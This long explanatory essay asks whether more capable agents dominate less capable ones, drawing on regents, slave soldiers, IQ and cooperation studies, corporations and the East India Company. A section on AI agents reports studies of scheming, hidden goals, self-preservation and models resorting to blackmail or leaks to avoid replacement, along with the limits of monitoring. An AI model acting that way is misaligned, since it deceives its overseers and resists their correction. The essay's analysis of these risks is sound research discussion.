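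Armstrong tested Hanson's example on real child rulers. Richard III was the official protector of the boy king Edward V of England, but he deposed Edward and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the main administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong also cites the Guangxu Emperor of China, who fits less well because he was an adult when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest in 1898.

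Other regents served their rulers well enough. William Marshal governed England for Henry III, who came to the throne at nine in 1216 and reigned for 56 years. Cardinal Mazarin ran France during Louis XIV's youth and used his position to build up one of the largest fortunes in the country, but Louis kept his throne and governed in person after Mazarin died. Intelligence doesn't easily explain why Richard took the throne and Mazarin didn't. Richard had royal blood and armed followers, so he could become king himself, which an Italian-born cardinal could not.

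Like famous conquests, these examples are a biased sample. The list Armstrong points to for further cases includes only rulers who lost their thrones as children. One of his readers objected that the useful figure is how often child rulers were deposed compared with adult rulers. Equal rates would be some evidence that the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does no harm, but nobody in the discussion worked out the rates.

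Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because a child ruler lacks experience, allies and military command as well as an adult's reasoning. Children also grow up, so a regent has only a few years before the gap closes, while the gap between people and AI may keep widening.

Carlier and Davidson suggest that guards who killed the rulers they protected may match many fears about AI more closely than the usual cases in economics do. Some of these guards were slave soldiers. Medieval Muslim rulers bought boys from outside their realms, many of them Turks from the steppe, and trained them as elite troops known as mamluks. The boys had no local family or allies, so rulers expected them to be loyal. But in 861, Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Samarra. In 1250, the mamluks of Egypt killed the sultan Turanshah, and mamluk sultans then ruled the country until the Ottomans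 conquered it in 1517.

The mamluks had more military skill and better organisation than their masters, and they held the weapons, but there is no reason to think they reasoned better. They could take over because no other force in the country was strong enough to stop them. The Janissaries, the Ottomans' slave infantry, killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and deposed several other sultans, but each time another member of the dynasty took the throne. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

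Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney compared rulers more systematically in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013). They found that rulers in Western Europe and the Islamic world stayed in power for about equally long in the eighth century, but that European kings later stayed in power longer. They attribute this partly to how rulers raised armies. European kings depended on local lords and had to bargain with them, while sultans with slave armies had less need to. Because the comparison covers rulers in general, it avoids the bias of a list of famous coups. But the two regions differed in many other ways, so it can't isolate the risk of relying on slave soldiers.

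### Mothers, babies and clever staff

In a BBC Radio 4 interview reported by ZME Science, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a baby controlling its mother was about the only example he knew of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. He added that evolution had done a lot to make this possible. He told The Spectator that a mother can't stand to hear her baby cry and cares a great deal about its welfare. He also conceded that the gap between mother and baby is smaller than the coming gap between AI and humans.

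Hinton has since turned the example into a proposal. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, reports that Hinton wants developers to make AI care for people as a mother cares for her child. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying "you can't fire your mother" to explain why he prefers this to treating AI as an assistant.

Under the proposal, humans would give up control in the ordinary sense. A baby can get food and comfort by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or how its mother spends her money. The bond also evolved, because a child carries its mother's genes and mothers who cared for their children left more descendants. AI systems have no such history with humans, so developers would have to create the attachment in training.

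Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had already given a much more common counterexample. In posts quoted by Futurism, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have staff and advisers who are smarter than they are, and that most people have no trouble leading such a group. The Decoder reported that he expects people to design AI to be "like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". According to Gizmodo, he also told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and cited Einstein.

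LeCun is right about small gaps. In the Swedish test data, doctors and academic economists outscore the members of parliament who vote on the budgets for hospitals and universities. But no minister's staff is as far ahead of the minister as an adult is of a baby. Clever staff also have reasons to obey besides a lack of ambition. They need their salaries, their boss can dismiss them, and courts can punish them for theft or treason. A minister who doubts one expert can ask another, but this works only if the experts don't collude and the minister can understand their disagreement.

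A reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans, humans ... will still be the "apex species"*, points out that dictators often start as staff members. The reply argues that an AI could seek control without any instinct for dominance, because control would help it achieve some other goal. It might gain control by being useful until people willingly handed over more decisions. One participant, who had run several companies, wrote that he had never wanted to dominate anyone, only to achieve the goals he had promised his shareholders. His experience suggests that people can seek and use power without enjoying it.

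Hinton and LeCun disagree more about the danger than about the remedy. According to The Decoder, LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. LeCun wants AI systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within guardrails that include subservience to humans and empathy. Both men therefore rely on the AI's motives, and neither expects people to outwit it. Evidence from human staff is of limited help here because employers don't design their employees' motives.

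### AI systems as agents

Researchers are applying principal-agent theory to AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economics of agency and the common law that governs human agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use the theory to explain scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's.

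Rauba and colleagues divide scheming into hidden action and hidden type. In hidden action, a system does something its principal doesn't want and conceals it, like an employee who shirks. In hidden type, a misaligned system behaves well until people trust it and give it more freedom, like a car dealer who conceals a fault until the sale is complete. They recommend countering hidden action with better monitoring and feedback based on results, and hidden type with tests that can tell superficial good behaviour from genuine good behaviour.

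Monitoring becomes harder as the gap grows. If checking an AI system's work takes a person longer than doing the work, there is little point in delegating it. Another AI can do the checking, but Rauba and colleagues note that the checker can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information in long texts. Christiano warned in 2019 that automated checkers might also come to seek influence.

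The argument that AI agents have conflicting goals rests largely on simulations. Rauba and colleagues report no new experiment, but cite tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In an earlier experiment, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave AI agents a simple online shopping task. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to differences in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. GPT-4, the more capable model, was therefore not the more opportunistic one, though both models are now long out of date.

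Payment is the hardest part of the theory to apply to AI. The steward works because the queen pays him, whereas an AI system works because training has made this its default behaviour. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages, but this would motivate only a system that wanted more of it. Unlike the queen, developers can also change what the agent wants. In the worked model, if a system wanted the task done for its own sake, effort would be no burden to it, so it would need no payment and earn no rent. Rauba and colleagues doubt that training rewards are enough to achieve this, because goals such as self-preservation have emerged despite them.

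## Groups and nations: why average skill seems to count for more than individual skill

The Swedish data and the stories of regents both concern what one able person can do. Garett Jones, the economist whose work on national IQ Patel cites, argues that intelligence in the narrow sense matters much more to a country than to any one person in it. If Jones is right, the modest rewards that able individuals earn are a poor guide to what many able minds could do together.

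### One percent and six percent

Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, reports that within a country, a person who scores 15 IQ points above another earns about 15 percent more, though the gap may be smaller. One study of rural Pakistan put it at 13 percent. Jones also reports that a 15-point difference in average IQ between countries goes with a difference of about 150 percent in output per worker. The World Economic Forum's *Why your nation's IQ matters more than your own* (2015) reports that each IQ point goes with 1 percent more income for a person and 6 percent more for a country.

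These percentages compound, so a gap of ten points works out as follows:

two people: 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10

two countries: 1.06¹⁰ ≈ 1.79

A person who scores 10 IQ points higher than another earns about 10 percent more, while a country whose average score is 10 points higher produces about 79 percent more per worker. The country figure comes from compounding a difference of 6 percent per point. Over 15 points, the same rate gives about 140 percent, close to Jones's rounder figure.

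Data on migrants help separate the effect of workers' own skill from the effect of the country they work in. Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, found that each extra point in a country's average IQ predicted 1 percent higher wages for its emigrants in the United States. Workers from two countries ten points apart would therefore differ in wages by only about 10 percent in the same economy, even though output per worker in their home countries differs by 79 percent. Jones and Schneider estimate that the direct effect of skill on a worker's own productivity explains about one-sixth of the world's income inequality, measured in logarithms. The estimate is rough because migrants aren't a random sample of their home populations. But most of the gap between countries seems to come from workers' surroundings, and the dispute is over whether other people's intelligence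 is the cause.

### How small differences in skill could add up

In *Hive Mind*, Jones proposes several ways in which able people make their neighbours more productive. One is that people who do well on tests tend to be more patient and so save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people use. Across countries, average IQ correlates at 0.64 with capital per unit of output. That fits the theory, but a country with honest courts would attract investment whatever its test scores.

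Jones also thinks more able voters choose better policies. In the United States, people with higher scores on a vocabulary test are more likely to agree with economists about markets and trade. This mechanism works only if the economists are right and voters get the policies they want. It also can't explain growth in countries without competitive elections, such as China.

The most interesting mechanism concerns teams in which one weak step spoils the product. The economist Michael Kremer named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product takes 50 steps and is worthless if any of them goes wrong. One team's workers get each step right 99 percent of the time, and another's 95 percent:

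0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The more reliable team makes nearly eight times as many good products, although each of its members is only about 4 percent more reliable. Jones reports that countries in the top tenth for test scores are about eight times as rich as those in the bottom tenth. The two ratios are similar because of the numbers chosen for the example, but the example shows that small differences in skill could in principle produce gaps that large.

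If skill multiplies in this way, it is puzzling that more skilled workers earn only a little more than others in the same country. Jones's working paper *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, which Econlib discusses, offers an explanation. The best workers do the work that a small mistake can ruin, and their productivity sets the general level of wages. Less skilled workers take jobs where mistakes do little damage, but their employers have to pay wages in line with that level. A hairdresser in a rich city earns far more than an equally good hairdresser in a poor one.

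However, organisation can substitute for much of this skill. If an inspector catches four out of five mistakes in time, workers who are right 95 percent of the time produce the same results as uninspected workers who are right 99 percent of the time. Real factories inspect and repair as they go, so the earlier example overstates how much output depends on individual skill. A country's advantage may come from having learned to run factories well.

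### Cooperation in the laboratory

Jones's remaining mechanism, cooperation, is the easiest to test. He collected results from experiments in which students at American universities played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. At universities where the average SAT score was 100 points higher, students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more. But universities differ in many other ways, including how well students know and trust one another.

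Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested university students with visual pattern puzzles, then invited high and low scorers back to separate sessions to play a repeated game in pairs. The students weren't told how the groups had been chosen. In each round, two players who both cooperated earned 48 units each, and two who both defected earned 25 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and left the other with 12. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner. A player who betrayed a cooperative partner therefore gained 2 units immediately but could lose 23 in every later round, and on average there were three more rounds to come.

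Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the early games. The high scorers then learned to cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time, while the low scorers stayed at about 40 percent. Proto and colleagues found that low scorers more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units and broke up a profitable partnership. Greater kindness alone doesn't explain the difference, because the high scorers also cooperated little when the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, except in one session. The two groups also did about equally well in games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain.

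In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, both groups cooperated more and their earnings converged. Low scorers earned about 3.5 units less per round when they played only with one another than they did in mixed sessions, while high scorers earned no more on their own. So the abler players made their partners better off and didn't exploit them. The stakes were small, at about £20 a person, and even the low scorers were university students, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens across a very large gap.

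Jones describes a similar pattern in negotiation. When students at Vanderbilt University haggled over only the price of tin, those with higher scores on a business school admissions test got no better deals. But when other students negotiated a complicated lease for a shop in a mall, pairs with higher average scores found more ways to increase the total value of the deal.

The players in the first set of cooperation experiments knew nothing about their partners' abilities. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2024), Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues showed some players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Players who saw that they had the higher score became about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the opening round, and the effect grew with the gap in scores. Their lower-scoring partners earned about 2.3 units less in that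 round, while the higher scorers earned about the same as before. The evidence was mixed on whether lower scorers also became less cooperative.

Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which two players earn something only if they coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives the first player 48 and the second 25, and the other reverses these amounts. Higher scorers who knew they had outscored their partners insisted more often on the outcome that paid them more. More pairs then failed to coordinate, so the higher scorers didn't get that outcome more often, but their partners got theirs less often. When the researchers cut the smaller payment from 25 to 12, the higher scorers stopped insisting, perhaps because they expected more resistance. Knowing about the gap led higher scorers to trust less and demand more, but it didn't increase their earnings.

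### Are groups of clever people clever groups?

Jones's argument assumes that a group's ability depends heavily on its members' ability, but Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) found only a weak link in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as individuals do on IQ tests. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, explained about 43 percent of the differences in performance. Its correlation was only 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the IQ of the cleverest member. Groups did better when their members took more equal turns in speaking and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more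 women also did better, which the researchers attributed to women's higher scores on the emotion-reading test.

*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) tested the same ideas in three studies with 312 people and found nearly the opposite. Individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. If this is right, collective intelligence is mostly the individual intelligence of a group's members.

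Woolley and her collaborators later pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and again found a general factor. How well members worked together was about twice as important as individual skill in predicting it. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies were the researchers' own, only about half had been published, and the analysis left out published studies by other researchers, most of which had conflicting results.

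The results depend on who did the research. In an earlier review, *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the collective intelligence factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. About 80 percent of the studies were too small to reliably detect the relationships they tested. Members' average IQ had almost no correlation (0.06) with how well the group did on a further task, but only five samples included both measures. Three older reviews of group performance, which cover more research, give a correlation of 0.28. When Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 Australian students in 29 groups, they found two factors instead of one, and no sign that turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women helped.

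Able members therefore probably help a group, but nobody has established by how much. Neither side's results show that groups multiply the benefit of ability, which Jones's argument requires. If Woolley is right, good collaboration can make up for modest ability, and if Bates and Gupta are right, a group of able people performs about as well as its members' scores would predict. Small groups that meet for an hour or two may be unable to show the effect Jones describes, since saving, voting and long production chains all work on a larger scale.

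### The trouble with national IQ scores

Jones's figure of 6 percent a point depends on knowing each country's average IQ, and for much of the world nobody has measured it well. He uses figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen compiled from published studies. Their first collection, in 2002, had results for 81 countries and estimated scores for another 104 from those of neighbouring or similar countries. Jones defends the figures, saying they agree with international school tests, but concedes that some of the studies tested whatever ordinary classrooms were available. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas reviewed the published results for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and estimated an average of about 82 on British norms, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. At that rate of 6 percent a point, an error of 12 points would double a country's predicted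 output.

A table of national averages can't confirm Lynn's belief that differences between countries are partly genetic. In rich countries, IQ scores rose by two or three points a decade during the twentieth century, a rise known as the Flynn effect. Over a hundred years that is 20 to 30 points, about as much as the 28-point range Jones reports across Asia. Genes don't change that fast, so living conditions can produce differences as large as those between countries.

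Health, food and schooling all affect scores. One study of two areas of rural India with similar schools and incomes found that children who drank water with too much fluoride scored 13 points lower. In an experiment in Pune, India, ten weeks of zinc supplements raised the number of correct answers on a pattern test by 15 to 25 percent. An extra year of school seems to add between one and four points, although some of this may come from practice with the kinds of questions on the tests. The tests also work less well outside the countries they were written for. Researchers in Bangladesh replaced "apple" with "mango" and "piano" with "flute", but still declined to convert their results into IQ points because nobody had established what scores were normal there.

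Rich countries have better schools, cleaner water and more food, so part of the correlation must come from wealth raising scores. Jones replies that East Asian countries already scored above 100 around 1960, when several were still poor, and that their scores changed little as they grew rich. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that wealth explains everything, though it relies on Lynn's data. But it counts against a simple version of Jones's theory. If China had high scores while it was poor, high scores weren't enough to make it rich. Its economy took off after the government changed its policies. At most, an able population may have helped it grow quickly once the new policies allowed it to.

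The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann avoided most of the problems with Lynn's samples by using international tests of mathematics and science, which sample each country's pupils systematically. Across 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, they found that scores one standard deviation higher went with about two percentage points more economic growth a year. Over forty years, two extra points a year would leave a country with more than twice the income it would otherwise have had. School tests measure what children have learned, so they aren't a measure of fixed ability.

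Better data don't settle what causes the link between national test scores and income. Jones and Schneider ran hundreds of statistical tests and found that national IQ still predicted income after they allowed for region, religion and openness to trade. These tests can't rule out an unmeasured cause, such as a competent government that runs both good schools and good courts. Hanushek and Woessmann ran a stronger test by comparing immigrants to the United States from the same country. The home country's test scores predicted the earnings of immigrants schooled there, but not of those schooled in America. This suggests that good schooling raises people's pay, and makes culture or ancestry a less likely explanation.

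But the comparison measures only the 1 percent that people gain from their own skills. It can't show that one person's skills raise everyone else's output by enough to make up the other 5. Hanushek himself had written earlier, with Dennis Kimko, that simple comparisons between countries "appear to overstate the causal impact" of test scores. Jones quotes the remark and suggests that the excess is the benefit people get from able neighbours. It could equally be the effect of institutions, and we can't tell the two apart from the available data.

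### Populations of AI systems

Even if the true figure is well below 6 percent, Jones's argument suggests comparing a population of AI systems with a population of people, as does Amodei's country of geniuses. Patel's physicists show that one brilliant mind rarely gets its way, but a company that can run one brilliant AI system can run thousands. In the 50-step example, one slightly more reliable worker added little alone, but a whole team of them made almost eight times as much as a team of less reliable workers.

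A country can produce more without gaining more power over others, though. Jones names Singapore and Finland among the countries with the highest test scores, and both are rich, but neither rules its neighbours. His evidence is relevant to how AI systems might come to produce most of the world's wealth, but much less relevant to whether they would use that wealth against people.

The argument also depends on AI systems cooperating with one another. Copies of a system that share a goal have no reason to betray each other, so they might do better than the high scorers in the laboratory. But copies that work for rival firms would have conflicting instructions, and the high scorers stopped cooperating when they didn't expect a long relationship. Copies also share weaknesses. If a system can't do one of the 50 steps, no copy of it can, and a copy may be poor at inspecting another copy's work because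 it tends to miss the same mistakes. A mixed team of people and AI systems might therefore be more productive than AI systems alone.

People would lose out only if the gains also failed to spill over to them, and Jones's theory suggests that the gains would spill over. He thinks it is usually better to be a less skilled member of a productive group than a highly skilled member of an unproductive one. People who move to a richer country earn more there, and low scorers in the experiments earned more when they played in mixed groups. If AI systems joined human economies as very able colleagues, people should benefit in the same way.

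This depends on more able people continuing to work with less able people. Jones gives an example, based on Kremer's theory, of four workers who work in pairs. Two have a quality of 1 and two have a quality of 0.5, and each pair's output is the product of its members' qualities. Mixed pairs each produce 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 1. If the workers sort themselves by quality, the better pair produces 1 and the weaker pair produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so total output rises by a quarter to 1.25. But if partners split their output equally, each better worker's income doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, while each weaker worker's income halves from 0.25 to 0.125.

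In a human economy, less skilled workers can escape this loss by taking jobs where mistakes do little damage, because there are too few highly skilled people to fill those jobs too. But firms could run enough copies of a capable AI system to fill them. Wages for such work might then fall towards the cost of running the system. The hairdresser would keep her advantage only as long as machines were bad at cutting hair or customers preferred a person. People could still share in the extra output by owning the systems or taxing the firms that run them, but they would then depend on property law and government for income that workers in rich countries now get from wages.

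## Corporations: organisations that can do what no single person can

Unlike the small groups that psychologists test, a large corporation can employ a hundred thousand people or more, keep them for years, and make things that none of them could make alone. Some writers conclude that corporations are already superhuman agents with goals of their own, living alongside humanity. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called them slow AIs.

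Some people conclude from this that AI will be about as manageable as corporations, which societies tax, regulate and sue, and which have helped make those societies rich. Others conclude that corporations are the real danger. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay that Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence as a version of its own unrestrained capitalism. Both conclusions assume that corporations resemble superintelligent machines in the respects that matter.

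### What more people can and can't do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety, argues that how closely a corporation resembles a superintelligence depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than its best engineer could alone. One team can work on the wing while another works on the cockpit, as long as they agree on how the parts fit together. Each team can also know more about its part than any one person could know about the whole aircraft.

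Choosing a move in chess or Go can't be divided among people in this way. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010, before computers could beat professionals. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that player, and so would lose to the world champion.

Asking everyone for a move and playing the best suggestion helps a little. Suppose each person's suggestions vary in quality along a bell curve, with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 suggestions will then score about 65 on average, the best of 100 about 75, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of 10,000 about 89. A single player whose ordinary moves score 90 would match all 10,000 people. These figures overstate the group's ability, because they assume that people's mistakes are unrelated and that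 somebody can tell which suggestion is best. When the program AlphaGo played its most famous move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator thought it was a mistake, and a committee of experts would probably have rejected it.

Extra people also do little for speed when one step has to wait for another. If a tenth of a job must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, *n* people need this fraction of the time that one person needs:

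0.1 + 0.9 / *n*

Ten people finish about five times as fast as one, but a million people can't quite finish ten times as fast.

AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, makes the same point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A system could think much faster than people, combine the work of a great many minds, or think better than people do. Corporations come close only to the second, collective kind. They can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but they can't write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity.

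How much better than individual people an AI system must be to outperform their organisations therefore also depends on the task. Grace imagines ranking mathematical problems by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10, then society as a whole can't solve one either. An AI system that could solve level 10 problems would surpass all of humanity at this task, even if it were only slightly better than the best mathematician. Other work can be divided among many people. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive, working on it. To outdo a project like that, AI would need to be closer to a workforce than to a single brilliant mind.

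Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, because no known method combines many people's judgement into a plan much better than any of them could produce alone. As a result, companies often act less cleverly than their smartest employee. The evidence is mostly everyday observation, such as share prices that fall as soon as a company announces something foolish, because investors immediately see a mistake the company had every reason to see first.

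### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played one game on Microsoft's gaming website against anyone who wanted to join in, with his opponents choosing each move by popular vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov moved every other day. Four strong players aged 14 to 19 served as coaches and each recommended a reply, and the public then had 18 hours to vote.

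Few of the voters did much analysis. According to *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), 90 to 95 percent saw only the coaches' recommendations. The others gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected the bulletin board with the mass of voters. Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, describe how she found a new tenth move on an old pocket chess set and lobbied another coach to support it. The move won the vote, and Kasparov called it a great move. Krush then kept a public record of possible moves and the best replies to them, and the World Team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

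Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Near the end, some voters boasted of stuffing the ballot, and one team member showed in a test that he could cast 5 percent of the votes by himself. A delayed email later kept Krush's advice off the website for a crucial vote. But computer analysis after the game showed that the team had already made its losing mistake on move 54, when it gave up a draw with a pawn sacrifice recommended by its best-organised members, Krush and others on the bulletin board.

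Arbital cites Kasparov's win as a sign of how little it helps to have more players. The physicist Michael Nielsen draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Kasparov versus the World*. He argues that the team played better than any of its members could have, since none was as strong as Kasparov, yet Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning. Kasparov could also read much of the team's discussion, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

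One of Nielsen's readers, a strong player, gave most of the credit to Krush and the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who sent her ideas. He put Khalifman only about 150 rating points below Kasparov. He also noted that having a day per move helps weaker players, who can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. If he is right, the crowd needed to play only about 150 points above its best member to match Kasparov. That is a real gain from collaboration, but it is small compared with the gap between the best human rating and the best possible machine, which is roughly 700 points on Vinding's figures.

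Two later games support this. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024. The following year Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, could only draw against more than 143,000 people and their five coaches. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that on move five, 35 percent of the team's voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and it fell just 700 votes short of being played. A huge, well-organised crowd can play at about the level of the best human, but none beat the champion in these three games.

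### The East India Company

Unlike players in a chess game, a corporation can also hire soldiers, borrow money and bribe its enemy's generals. The East India Company did all three and is the strongest example of a corporation that came to rule states.

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 and gave its London merchants a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. A 1661 charter allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was a form of government long before its great conquests, because it already ran settlements such as Madras and Bombay with its own courts, taxes and soldiers. It was still weak in the 1680s, when it went to war with Aurangzeb, the Mughal emperor who ruled most of India, and had to beg his pardon and pay a fine.

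The East India Company's opportunity came after the Mughal empire broke up. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the Company's men, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. Most of the larger army never fought, because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides in return for the throne. The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, had backed the plot. In 1765, after another victory, the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which had at least twenty million inhabitants. William Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that the Company took over with 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers. By 1803 its army had grown to about 200,000 men.

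The Company's officers did not need to reason better than Indian rulers to do this. They had well-drilled infantry, but their rivals soon trained similar troops. Dalrymple attributes much of the Company's success to Indian financiers, who chose to lend to it partly because it repaid reliably. The Company used the loans to pay soldiers, who won territory, and taxes from that territory made it easier to borrow again.

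The conquest also served the private interests of the Company's employees, as well as the corporation's pursuit of profit. The directors in London often complained about the cost of wars, but a letter took about six months to reach India, and the men there stood to make fortunes. Clive received £234,000 after Plassey, an extreme case of an agent profiting from a position his employer could not closely supervise. Employees' self-interest had sometimes helped the Company. In *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014), the sociologist Emily Erikson argues that their private trading opened new markets for it. In Bengal, though, the population bore most of the harm. The Company kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed somewhere between one million and ten million people.

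Parliament gained control mainly because the Company ran short of money. In 1772 the Company asked the government for a rescue, and in return for a loan of £1.4 million it had to accept the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general for its Indian territories and a royal court in Calcutta. In 1784 Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers and declared that schemes of conquest were contrary to the nation's wishes. The conquests continued anyway, and some of the largest came between 1798 and 1805. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading at all from 1833. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the next year Parliament transferred the Company's Indian territories to the Crown, 85 years after the first act to regulate it.

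### Does the case for AI risk prove too much?

Few other corporations have conquered anything. Grace uses their ordinary record to test the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout:

1. Corporations pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
2. Those goals are likely to be terrible for humanity. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals, and one that cares only about revenue could be useful for a while before it did blatant harm.
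3. Corporations are far more capable than individual people, so they will either destroy humanity quickly or gather resources until they control the future.

The problems the argument raises with corporations are real, but hardly anybody expects corporations to wipe out humanity. If the reasoning fails for corporations, Grace says, the argument about AI must be missing something. She anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, that they aren't smart enough, and that they don't pursue their goals consistently. Any of these could be right, but then anyone making the argument about AI has to state the difference and show that AI systems lack whatever makes corporations safe.

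This demand is reasonable, but it shows only that the short version of the argument is incomplete, not that AI is safe. The corporate version is also less absurd than it looks, because the East India Company did gather resources in Bengal until it controlled other people's future.

Arbital describes most of the missing differences between corporations and advanced AI. A corporation's directors, staff and shareholders are human. Even the employees of tobacco companies, which have done great harm, would object to a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. A company is also limited by how fast its people can think, which gives governments time to react. And an AI system might improve the algorithms it runs on, while a corporation can't redesign its employees' brains.

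Corporations also face rival firms, alliances of firms and governments of similar or greater size, whose people think just as fast and as well. And the law can punish individual managers. A chief executive who had a competitor murdered would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to shareholders.

These restraints have limits. Human staff are a good safeguard against a plan that would kill them, but a much weaker one against harm to strangers. The Company's tax collectors, for example, didn't starve in the famine. Punishing managers also didn't work well when the crimes were six months away by sea. Parliament investigated Clive and tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, but convicted neither.

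Arbital rejects both popular conclusions. It argues that corporations differ too much from a superintelligence for their record to show that a superintelligence would be safe. It also argues that people who call corporations the real danger are changing the subject, unless they have first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

### Governments as the better comparison

If the greatest risks come from the most powerful organisations, governments are more relevant than corporations, since those of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments also have a worse record. In *Tombstone*, the journalist Yang Jisheng estimates that 36 million people starved in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese government's campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation, which began in 1958. Governments have also built enough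 nuclear weapons to destroy most large cities and have come close to using them several times.

Corporations can cause harm on a similar scale over decades. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. But smokers bought the cigarettes, even if the companies misled them about the danger, whereas the villagers of 1959 couldn't refuse to hand over their grain. The power to compel people matters more than the number of deaths when the question is about domination.

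The record of governments also weakens two of the replies to Grace. Governments consist of humans too, and enough officials and soldiers carried out the orders. Corporations have behaved as well as they have partly because governments have power over them. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear arsenal. The East India Company did its worst damage in Bengal before Parliament regulated it, when no stronger state was left there to stop it. Still, no government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever, so even this worse record contains no example of permanent control over everyone.

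### What an AI-run organisation would lose

If AI systems did most of an organisation's work and made most of its decisions, the clearest change would be that human speed no longer limited its planning. It could change its plans many times in the hours a regulator needs to arrange a meeting, though building a factory or winning a court case would still take months or years.

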